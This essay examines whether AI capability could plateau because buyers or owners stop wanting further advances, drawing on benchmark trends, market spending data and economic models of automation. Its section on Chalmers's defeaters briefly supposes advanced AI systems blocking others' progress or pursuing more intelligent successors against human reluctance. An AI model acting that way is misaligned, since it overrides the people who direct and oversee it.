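# Could AI progress stop because no one needs or directs further advances?

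## What the hypothesis claims and what could stop AI progress

AI systems have grown steadily more capable since the early 2020s, and forecasters disagree about how long this will continue. Capability means what a system can do (prove a theorem, write a working program, read a medical scan), not how many people use it or what it costs to run. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A plateau is a lasting period when the best systems' capability stays roughly level.

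Most arguments that AI progress will plateau are about supply. Developers might run out of training text, chips, electricity or good ideas. A less familiar argument is that demand could run out. Frontier models are expensive to build, and someone has to decide to build them. Progress could therefore end even with plenty of data and chips, if everyone who could fund or direct the next advance no longer wants it.

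Spelled out in full, this hypothesis is a chain of claims:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work that people now do for pay.
2. A small number of people can own and run those systems without the labour of everyone else.
3. Those few people have what they want, and more capable systems would add little to it.
4. Nobody else has the money or the power to obtain further progress.
5. Capability therefore levels off.

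The claim that machines will do most paid work is economic. So, mostly, is the claim of satiation, the point at which more of something is worth little or nothing to a buyer or ruler. Whether a handful of people could run everything is a more political question than it looks, because owners and rulers have so far depended on employees, officials and soldiers who can refuse. The exclusion of everyone else is both political and economic, because people can't pay for research without wages or order it without votes or weapons. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that AI systems won't keep improving their successors when no human asks, either because they lack the means or because they decline.

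This argument requires all four premises to be true. If each has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6 per cent, before considering the AI systems themselves. These odds are only an illustration, and the result understates the probability of the wider idea, because progress could stop in other ways. Ordinary buyers might lose interest in better models without any concentration of power, or a prosperous public might vote to stop. However, the premises also have to stay true for a long time, which lowers the probability, since a ruler who is content this decade may want something new in the next.

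### Telling a plateau from its lookalikes

A claim that AI progress has plateaued needs a measure of AI capability. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single scale. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that took several benchmarks. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and refits everything as new results come in, so older scores can move by a few points. Only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

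Scores on that scale show no sign of a plateau. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A separate Epoch AI analysis going back to December 2021 puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. The record was 155 in December 2025 and 162 in June 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, scored 166. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top places by November. Fable 5.2 also took the lead on a second index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI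 Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That index gives no long trend, because Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for its latest version.

A halt would take time to detect. OpenAI's o1, the record holder in December 2024, went unbeaten for 104 days before progress resumed. Epoch's margin of error for a new model is about three points either way, or two to three months of progress at the current pace. Half a year of flat scores would suggest a halt, but anything shorter is probably noise.

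People often mistake three other outcomes for a plateau. One is slower growth. If the pace fell from 15 points a year back to 8, the frontier would still advance by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 every two and a half years. Much philosophical scepticism about AI supports only a slowdown. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good grounds to expect a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence. His argument is compatible with capability rising by a constant amount every year. Of the growth curves he distinguishes, only the logistic one, which rises fast and then flattens, ends in a plateau. His example is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 and which the United Nations projected in 2019 would flatten at around 11 billion by 2100.

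AI use can also level off while capability keeps rising, or keep spreading for years after capability stops rising. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, yet adoption probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years to reach hospitals. Models can also score well on tests but fall short on real work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. AI therefore does not yet do most work, which is the condition that starts the chain, and present trends cannot show how the people who benefit would behave once it does.

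Finally, an end to AI progress is distinct from an end to economic growth and does not imply one. Output could keep rising for decades after AI capabilities stopped improving, as firms made more copies of the same systems and put them to new uses. Output could also fall in a depression while a few well-funded laboratories kept advancing AI.

### Chalmers's obstacles and defeaters

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) takes seriously the prospect of AI progress going very far and sets out what could stop it. He starts from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could do the same in turn, until the result was far beyond any human. Chalmers wanted doubters to say exactly where this sequence breaks. On his analysis, it needs an ability that amplifies itself, a correlation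 between that ability and others that people care about, and the manifestation of those abilities, meaning that whoever has them uses them.

Structural obstacles prevent the self-amplification. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation of machines to the next. Chalmers illustrates the shrinking with a gain of 10 per cent that leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent. If the gains keep halving, they add up to about 21 per cent however many generations follow, so progress would level off even if everybody kept trying to advance it. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but is inclined to doubt that returns would diminish, because small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what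 they build.

A correlation obstacle would mean that AI improves at some abilities but not at the ones that matter. Systems might become ever better programmers without becoming better at science, social problems, or making war or peace. Chalmers leaves open how far this would go. Current models show a mild version of it. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on a mathematics edition of the index but 164 on the software engineering edition, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

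Manifestation obstacles leave an existing ability unused. Chalmers calls their causes defeaters, which he defines as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems. The definition rests on the principle that someone who is able to do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. A defeater therefore has to affect the circumstances or the motivation.

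Situational defeaters are circumstances that could stop progress. Chalmers mentions global war, a nanotechnology accident, disasters caused by AI systems, and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters arise when people or AI systems are disinclined to pursue further advances or actively prevent them. Most people might turn against the project as it came close to succeeding. Governments might block it by legal, financial or military means, though Chalmers doubts that they could do so indefinitely. When he discussed the question at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Advanced AI systems might also stop others from making progress, or decline to create their own successors. In his later reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers narrows motivational defeaters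 to disinterest or a decision not to create successor systems.

Chalmers thinks it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters, but that motivational ones are the most likely. He supports this ranking less well than his classification of defeaters. He reaches it largely by elimination, because he finds the other obstacles unpersuasive, and he does not estimate how probable disinclination is. He was also writing in 2010, when he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades and had no AI companies with customers and research budgets to observe.

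Chalmers considers a strong reply. If a single system of greater than human intelligence places great value on creating still more intelligent ones, the reluctance of everyone else seems not to matter, and an intelligence explosion follows. He accepts that this may well be right if such a system comes first. If it comes later, other advanced systems may already be able to control it, and the explosion may still not happen.

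The same reasoning applies to people. Widespread indifference won't stop progress as long as one firm, state or machine is both able and willing to continue. For progress to end through lack of motive, either everyone capable of continuing must be unwilling, or the unwilling must be able to restrain the rest. The chain of claims relies on both, since it assumes that the few who control AI don't want to advance it and that everyone else is shut out. This makes it one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters. The number of independent developers matters so much because each additional one makes it more likely that someone will want to continue.

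### The usual plateau scenarios

Forecasters who describe a plateau usually have causes in mind other than a lack of need or direction. The *International AI Safety Report* includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which considers all four plausible. In "Progress stalls", AI systems in 2030 quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable, need detailed prompting and review, and lack robust abilities to learn new skills. In this scenario, existing methods hit fundamental limits after 2025. The possible causes are diminishing returns from larger training runs, trouble obtaining computing power or other inputs, a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs, and a significant drop in investment. In a separate scenario, "Progress slows", incremental gains continue at a lower rate. The index readings from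 2026 do not look like the start of a stall.

Bengio and colleagues consider most of the physical limits real but not imminent. Developers already train on datasets nearly as large as the stock of high-quality public text, though images, video and machine-generated data could provide more training material. The largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and construction now under way in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts.

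The OECD compares a stall in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limitations. The comparison fits the motivational hypothesis at least as well, because engineers knew how to make airliners faster but too few people would pay for the extra speed. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and when it retired, no airline replaced it with anything as fast.

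Technical and motivational causes also interact, because the harder further advances become, the more they depend on someone wanting them enough to invest the extra effort. Thorstad cites the history of computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry put vastly more labour and capital into the work. If companies had lost interest in 1990, improvement would have slowed sharply, even with the physics unchanged.

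In the OECD's stall, a drop in investment is the cause closest to a failure of motive, but investors would pull back out of disappointment. Frontier training runs cost about $500 million in computing alone when Bengio and colleagues wrote, and they expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If revenue does not follow, companies may cut back sharply. Under the motivational hypothesis, spending stops for the opposite reason, because existing systems already do what their owners want. Disappointed investors would return for a cheaper or more reliable method, whereas satisfied owners would have little use for one. Bengio and colleagues give a small example of technical progress without matching commercial value. OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though it had improved as much as the company's scaling trends predicted. OpenAI went on to build better models,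 so this shows only that buyers and developers can reject a particular improvement.

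## Whether buyers will keep paying for more capable models

GPT-4.5 was only one product, but if buyers turned down every more capable model, nobody could recover the cost of building the next one. Many product markets reach this point. Once a washing machine gets clothes clean, few people will pay extra for one that gets them cleaner, so manufacturers compete by making machines that are quieter and cheaper to buy and run.

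In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine learning researcher Raffel (2026) also uses the example of airliners. He says, drawing on a talk by Maciej Cegłowski, that Boeing developed the 747 around 1965 as a sideline to its main project, a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

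Raffel wonders whether language models will go the same way. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that training costs grow about fivefold a year, and he finds it hard to imagine what ordinary users would gain from the extra spending. In one of his examples, the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He concludes that perhaps developers should stop scaling up and work harder on shrinking the models that are already good enough.

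The comparison with faster airliners is weak in one respect, because a more capable model can finish jobs that its predecessor couldn't do at all, while a faster airliner only gets the same passenger to the same city sooner. The model's value depends on what those jobs are worth.

### What the unserved tasks are worth

Suppose that every task has a difficulty and a value, and that a model of capability *c* completes all tasks up to difficulty *c* and none beyond it. The extra value of a better model, of capability *c′*, is then the total value of the tasks whose difficulty lies between *c* and *c′*. Buyers are satiated when that total is small, either because few tasks remain or because the remaining ones have little value.

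Suppose a firm has 95 easy tasks worth $1 each and 5 hard ones worth $100 each, and its current model does only the easy ones. The model handles 95 per cent of the tasks, and most of the staff would call it good enough. But it delivers only $95 of value and misses the other $500, or 84 per cent of the total. The firm would pay up to $500 for a model that could do the rest. If the hard tasks were worth $1 each, the current model would still handle 95 per cent of the tasks, but the firm would pay at most $5 for one that could do the rest.

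Counting the jobs each model does still understates demand for a better model after it arrives, because a sensible firm keeps using the cheap model for easy work. If 5 per cent of a firm's jobs are hard, and it pays $20 for each of those and 10 cents for each easy one, the better model receives 91 per cent of the firm's spending.

Spending is therefore a better guide to a model's value than usage, but it can still be much lower than that value. Competition pushes prices down, and a developer who charges by the amount of text earns no more for a discovery than for a form letter of the same length. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in an automated laboratory. The partners reported a 40 per cent cut in the cost of producing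 one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product derived from the work, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI gets a share of the proceeds.

The example also assumes that a model either can or can't do a task, but real models often succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, says in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of 'good enough' AI has arrived* that running a cheap model six times to get one right answer may cost practically nothing. He thinks almost every user would rather pay $20 a month for a near-guarantee of getting it the first time. So a better model can be worth paying for even on tasks that a weaker one can manage.

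### The shift to cheaper models

Developers charge businesses by the token for much of their access to AI models. A token is a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long. Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for more than 70,000 American businesses, publishes monthly figures on its customers' AI spending. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, looked at Fable 5 a month after its release in the summer of 2026. He considered it the best model on the market, yet it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending there. Fable cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Kharazian concluded that Fable had revealed an upper limit on what businesses would pay.

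Other figures from Ramp support him. In July businesses spent three and a half times as much on the older Opus 4.8 as on Fable, according to a breakdown that Willison (2026) reproduces. Anthropic released Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model, late that month. The newspaper article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Opus 5 soon overtook Fable in business spending.

The average price that businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 by early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Developers had cut prices, and customers were also switching to cheaper models. Some firms had made a mid-tier model the default for all employees. Frontier models' share of tokens had fallen to 45 per cent from a peak of 53 per cent in August, but it was still higher than at the start of July.

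Kharazian's explanation is more about the alternatives than about buyers being content with what they have. He told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that businesses are willing to pay high prices but compare expensive products with mid-tier ones that "are also really good". This isn't quite satiation, because someone who buys a slightly weaker model at half the price may still want the stronger one and would take it if it cost less.

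Software increasingly chooses the model for buyers. A router sends each request to whichever model suits it, so a request for a summary and a multi-step reasoning problem now go to different models, as The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026) explains. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' applications to hundreds of models. According to its *AI Gateway production index*, high-volume workloads on the gateway use more than 30 different models on average. Routing lowers frontier models' share of usage, but the firm in the example would use a router whether its hard tasks were worth $100 or $2. The spread of routers is therefore weak evidence that buyers have all the capability they need.

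Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, give the most detailed account of which models buyers choose. They collected data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, and measured the models' capability with Artificial Analysis's index. In December 2025 the best model available scored above 0.7, but nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Programmers used the most capable models, which scored 0.51 on average, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The researchers conclude that for many uses, the extra capability of the best models doesn't appear to justify its price.

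Frontier models' share of use on OpenRouter didn't grow in the following months. The investor Tunguz matched the marketplace's weekly rankings to Artificial Analysis scores and counted the tokens from models that scored within 10 per cent of the best. Their share was about 17.5 per cent from November 2025 to January 2026 and 14.6 per cent from March to May. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly young firms that build apps, and its rankings omit what people buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which biases them against frontier models.

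The same OpenRouter data contain evidence against satiation. The score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, whereas buyers satisfied with their models' capability would have stayed at that level and saved money as prices fell. A later version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms as upgrading to more capable models as prices fall.

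Upgrading to a newer model doesn't show how much a buyer values capability. Developers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its partners, often launch a new version at about the price of the old one, so buyers who switch get the improvement at little or no extra cost. Switching shows that they care at least somewhat about capability, but they might be willing to pay very little for it.

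### Where buyers pay for the frontier

Of all buyers, programmers keep most closely to the most capable models, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter. The most-used model among programmers there changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while other developers' models barely lost any. But even these customers, the most demanding group, will trade some capability for speed and price. In late August xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model, and it displaced Anthropic's models as the programmers' favourite.

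Vercel's figures show that usage and spending diverge, much as in the worked example. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, accounted for 29 per cent of the gateway's tokens in June 2026 but less than 4 per cent of spending (Vercel, 2026). Anthropic received at least 72 per cent of spending in every use that Vercel classes as high-stakes. Customers were also paying a larger premium for Anthropic's models, even though cheaper models had improved. Vercel reported in August that the average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from all other developers in July, up from 3.4 times in June.

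| Models | Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, of all gateway use | June | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Anthropic, of all gateway use | July | 30% | 65.1% | Vercel |
| Claude Fable 5, of purchases from Anthropic | July | 6% | 11.4% | Ramp |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, of purchases from OpenAI | July | 25% | 23% | Ramp |

Fable 5 also looks more successful on Vercel's gateway than in Ramp's data. It reached 22 per cent of Opus 4.8's request volume within four days of its release on June 9, before US export controls took it off the market for three weeks. In July it accounted for 13.2 per cent of all spending on the gateway, which was about a fifth of Anthropic's total there and nearly twice the share Ramp found. Differences between the two sets of customers probably explain much of the gap. Vercel's customers are software developers,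 and the gateway's largest use is coding agents (programs that write and run code over many steps with little supervision).

Buyers can shift towards cheap and expensive models at the same time. In May 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models are among the cheapest, went from under 1 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway to 17 per cent. In the same month customers paid almost 20 per cent more per token on average, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The average could rise only because, outside DeepSeek, customers shifted towards more expensive models or paid more for the ones they already used.

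There is much less evidence that buyers outside programming pay for frontier models. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, though they were spending less than in the summer. Customer support's share grew fastest, from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheap, fast models.

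### How demand responds to price

Prices fall so quickly that a developer's income depends on how much more its customers buy as a result. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. A small price cut leaves total spending unchanged at an elasticity of −1 and increases it at −2. People in the AI industry call this increase in spending the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared after the Watt steam engine used coal more efficiently. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thought in June 2026 that AI was following the same pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

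Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from 32,539 daily observations of open-source models that several companies host at different prices. A simple comparison across all models gave −0.55, but this is biased because better models tend to cost more and still attract more users. Comparing different hosts of the same model gave −1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, was −1.11. At that elasticity, a 10 per cent price cut raises volume by about 12 per cent and spending by about 1 per cent.

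The margin of error on that estimate easily includes −1. The estimate also overstates the whole market's response, because a customer who moves from one host to a cheaper one adds nothing to total demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their results as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run, but say the effect could be larger over several years, as firms have time to adopt AI.

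Spending data from late 2026 fit the cautious reading, though three months is too short a period to settle the question. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, spending on tokens hardly grew in August and September, although volumes rose. In October AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent while the average price fell by 21 per cent. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses bought about 29 per cent more tokens, slightly more than the 27 per cent needed to keep their spending level. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said the Jevons paradox had broken but allowed that the lull might not last.

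These figures all measure how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper, not how much they would pay for more capable AI. Buyers who use only a little more of a product when its price falls can still pay a great deal for something new. Patients don't take more antibiotics when the price halves, for example, but they would pay for one that cured an infection nothing else could.

### Whether cheap models create demand for better ones

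Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*, accepts that most tasks don't need the best model, but he expects demand for the frontier to grow. Cheap AI brings in new users who form new habits, and he told Fast Company Middle East that those habits "eventually generate demand for capabilities that only the frontier can satisfy". Internet connections are a precedent. The business school IMD points out that when bandwidth became cheap, firms streamed video as well as sending email, and their spending on connectivity didn't collapse. In the worked example, the number of hard tasks isn't fixed at five, because a firm that has automated its easy work notices harder work that it never thought of giving to a machine.

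Azhar argues that cheaper tokens lead to more use, and that more use creates a need for better models. The growth in volume is good evidence for the first step, but the second is harder to confirm. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) looks at businesses that use platforms for open-source and Chinese models. In June they spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical business that pays for AI, and 96.4 per cent of them also bought from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cheap models evidently hadn't replaced expensive ones at these firms. But the firms may be enthusiasts who buy everything, in which case cheap models didn't create their demand for frontier models.

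Agents offer a sharper test, because weaker models fail most often on long unsupervised tasks. If cheap AI had led businesses to hand over whole projects, agents would be working through the weekend, so Kharazian and his colleague Ryan Stevens measured how much token usage falls on Sundays. An even spread over the week would put the share at 14.3 per cent, but it was 9.8 per cent at the end of 2025 and had dropped to 6.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

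The test can't detect agents that run mainly from Monday to Friday, so demand from agents may be larger than the Sunday figures suggest. Those figures are still evidence against the claim that autonomous agents had created a large new source of demand by late 2026. The growth in customer support is also evidence against the second step of Azhar's argument, since cheap models seem able to handle this new use. His argument fits software engineering well but has little support elsewhere so far.

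But there are clearly hard tasks of high value. Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and employers pay far more for employees than for tokens. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), even the top 1 per cent of firms spent less than half an engineer's salary on AI per employee. As long as there is paid work that models can't do reliably, there is real money corresponding to the $500 in the example.

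### Progress as lower prices or as higher capability

AI companies can pass on the same technical advance as a lower price or as a better model. In 2025 buyers mostly chose the better model. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model in GPT-4's class cost a thousandth of what it did two years earlier, yet the average price developers paid per token on OpenRouter stayed fairly steady because they kept moving to newer models. In the summer of 2026 buyers took more of the gain as savings. According to Peterson, the number of tokens OpenAI sold through Vercel's gateway nearly doubled from June to July, but their value at published prices rose only about 15 per cent.

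If buyers wanted only savings, developers would have no reason to extend AI's capabilities, only to make the existing ones cheaper. Capability would then level off while AI spread to more people and more uses, and most customers would still feel that progress was rapid. But developers can still charge a premium for their most capable models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that prices have fallen at the low and middle tiers, while prices for flagship models have held steady or fallen more slowly.

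Lower token prices also let buyers take on harder tasks with the same budget, because reasoning models do better on hard problems when they can work through more steps. Developers and users have spent the savings on better results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that larger models and longer reasoning at the frontier have offset, and sometimes more than offset, the fall in unit costs.

Raffel's programme of shrinking good-enough models also depends partly on frontier models. One common way to improve a small model is distillation, which means training it to imitate the outputs of a larger one, so someone has to build the larger model first. If everyone took Raffel's advice, small models could keep getting cheaper, but their developers would lose a source of new abilities.

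Demand for the most capable models could continue even if most buyers lost interest, because few of them pay for those models now. Ramp estimates that about 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms. In October, the median firm in that group spent $10,200 per employee, compared with $16.32 for the median business. The typical firm's view that AI is already good enough therefore has little effect on developers' decisions about whether to build the next model.

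Such a narrow base is also fragile. The top 1 per cent are largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, and a bad year for investors could hurt them all at once. They would then stop buying even though they still wanted better models. Developers therefore have a reason to look for other ways to get paid for hard tasks. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference in September that she would like to charge business customers only for completed work. A developer that did this could charge a share of the $100 that each hard task is worth, however few tokens the task took.

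## Whether demand survives when people lose their wages

Businesses that pay for AI sell mostly, either directly or through other businesses, to people who live on wages. If those people lose their jobs to AI, the businesses could lose the sales that pay for it. The economist David Ricardo raised a similar worry about factory machines. As Krugman recounts, Ricardo changed his mind by 1821 and concluded that replacing workers with machinery is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

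Applied to AI progress, the argument is:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because it costs less.
2. Total wages fall.
3. Households buy less, though they want as much as before.
4. Firms' sales fall.
5. Firms have no reason to pay for better AI, so developers stop building it.

When a firm stops paying a worker, it keeps the wage as profit or passes it on to customers through lower prices. People who argue that lost wages will reduce demand tend to overlook that somebody still has this money. Total spending falls only if the people who now have it neither spend it on consumption nor invest it in something new.

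### Whether wages fall

Workers can receive a smaller share of income and still earn more. If their share fell from 60 to 10 per cent while output grew tenfold, total wages would rise by two-thirds, but if output only doubled, total wages would fall by two-thirds.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share of US income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. It estimates that more automation would lower the share further but raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which wages fall only if AI can replace workers more easily than any existing estimate suggests. But those estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people, so they may be a poor guide to AI that doesn't need them.

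*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do all work, and finds that wages could rise or fall. Partial automation tends to raise wages, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do and have more equipment to help them. Once few such tasks remain, this effect disappears. In one simulation the paper describes, wages rise, then fall and stay low. Wages can also fall because investors put money into robots instead of equipment for human workers.

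The labour data so far show no general collapse. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites more than 100,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in over half the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. A company's own explanation is weak evidence, though, because citing AI sounds better to investors than admitting to having hired too many people.

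Economists disagree most about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their 2025 study in August 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the 2025 version as an early sign that AI is hurting entry-level workers. Humlum and Vestergaard were more sceptical in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which Trammell and Korinek cite as evidence that productivity gains have been modest. It is also hard to isolate AI as the cause, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers anyway.

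Even if AI explains the whole gap, losses among the youngest workers in some occupations are too small to noticeably lower national consumption. The data therefore can't yet test the later steps of the argument, so the evidence for those steps is theoretical.

### What owners do with the money

Suppose an economy can produce $100 of goods and services a year. Workers receive $60 and spend it all. Owners receive $40 and spend $16 on consumption and $24 on new buildings and machines. Firms sell everything they can make.

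AI then reduces the workers' share from 60 to 10 per cent of income. Firms can still sell $100 of output only if owners buy $90 of it. If owners keep buying $40 worth, sales fall to about $44, because workers receive a tenth of the smaller income and have only about $4 to spend.

| Owners buy | Workers buy | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| $40, as before | $4 | $44 |
| $63 | $7 | $70 |
| $90 | $10 | $100 |

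If owners divided their new income in the same proportions as before, they would consume $36 and invest $54. Investing more than half of output would be very unusual. Even China, which invests an exceptionally large share of its output, has stayed below half. If owners didn't want to consume more than $16, they would have to invest $74. AI would presumably also raise how much the economy can produce. If that capacity doubled to $200, owners would have to buy $180 worth.

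Buying land, old paintings or existing shares wouldn't itself add to demand, because it only passes the money to the seller. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates normally fall until building new things becomes attractive. This can fail when rates are already near zero, and then sales drop instead. A government could also tax the owners and give the money to households, which would spend it.

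Many economic models can't show such a slump because they assume that firms always sell what they can produce. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges in an appendix that output in its simulation always stays at its potential, so lost jobs can't cause a recession through weak demand.

### Firms that automate away their own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model to show why firms would lay off workers even if they could see that this would lose them customers. In the model, several identical firms sell to the workers of their own sector, and each decides how much of its work to give to AI.

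Using the proportions from one of the paper's illustrations, suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same job for $30, so the firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35 in sales. But if ten firms share the market equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

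Each further task also costs more to automate. A firm acting alone keeps automating until the next task would cost $66.50 to convert, which is its $70 saving minus its $3.50 loss. If the ten firms could act as one, they would stop at $35. Since the conversion cost rises in proportion to the share of work automated, the ten firms automate 1.9 times as much as would be best for them jointly. They do so even if they foresee the result, because each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do. Both workers and owners end up worse off than if the firms had held back.

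This model supports the claim that automation can destroy sales, but not the conclusion that firms then stop wanting AI. A firm compares the $70 it saves with the $3.50 it loses, and neither figure depends on total sales, so firms in the model keep automating as the market shrinks. For the same reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would raise every firm's sales without changing how much it automates.

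Market size does affect one reason firms want better AI. A more capable system can help a firm produce more and take sales from its rivals, but those sales are worth less in a poor market. The model also leaves out AI developers, since its firms only adopt AI that already exists. A developer has to recover the fixed cost of a training run from its customers, so a deep slump could stop work on new frontier models while other firms kept installing existing ones. This is the most plausible way for lost wages to produce a plateau.

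How much demand disappears depends heavily on how much of their profits the owners spend. In the basic version of the model, they spend none on the sector's products. In an extension they spend some, and the problem disappears if they spend enough of each saving to replace the lost sales. In the example, that is $35 of each $70 saved, or half. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think owners are unlikely to spend that much, but their model includes only spending within the sector and doesn't treat investment separately. In a whole economy, money that owners put into houses, power stations or data centres also generates sales.

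### Why owners might keep investing

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argue that under full automation, almost all income would go to the people who own the robots. Today, extra capital soon becomes less useful because it needs workers to operate it. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so a country that keeps buying hammers earns less and less on each, while its scarce workers become more valuable and their wages rise. Under full automation, robots would stay useful as they multiply because they wouldn't need workers to operate them.

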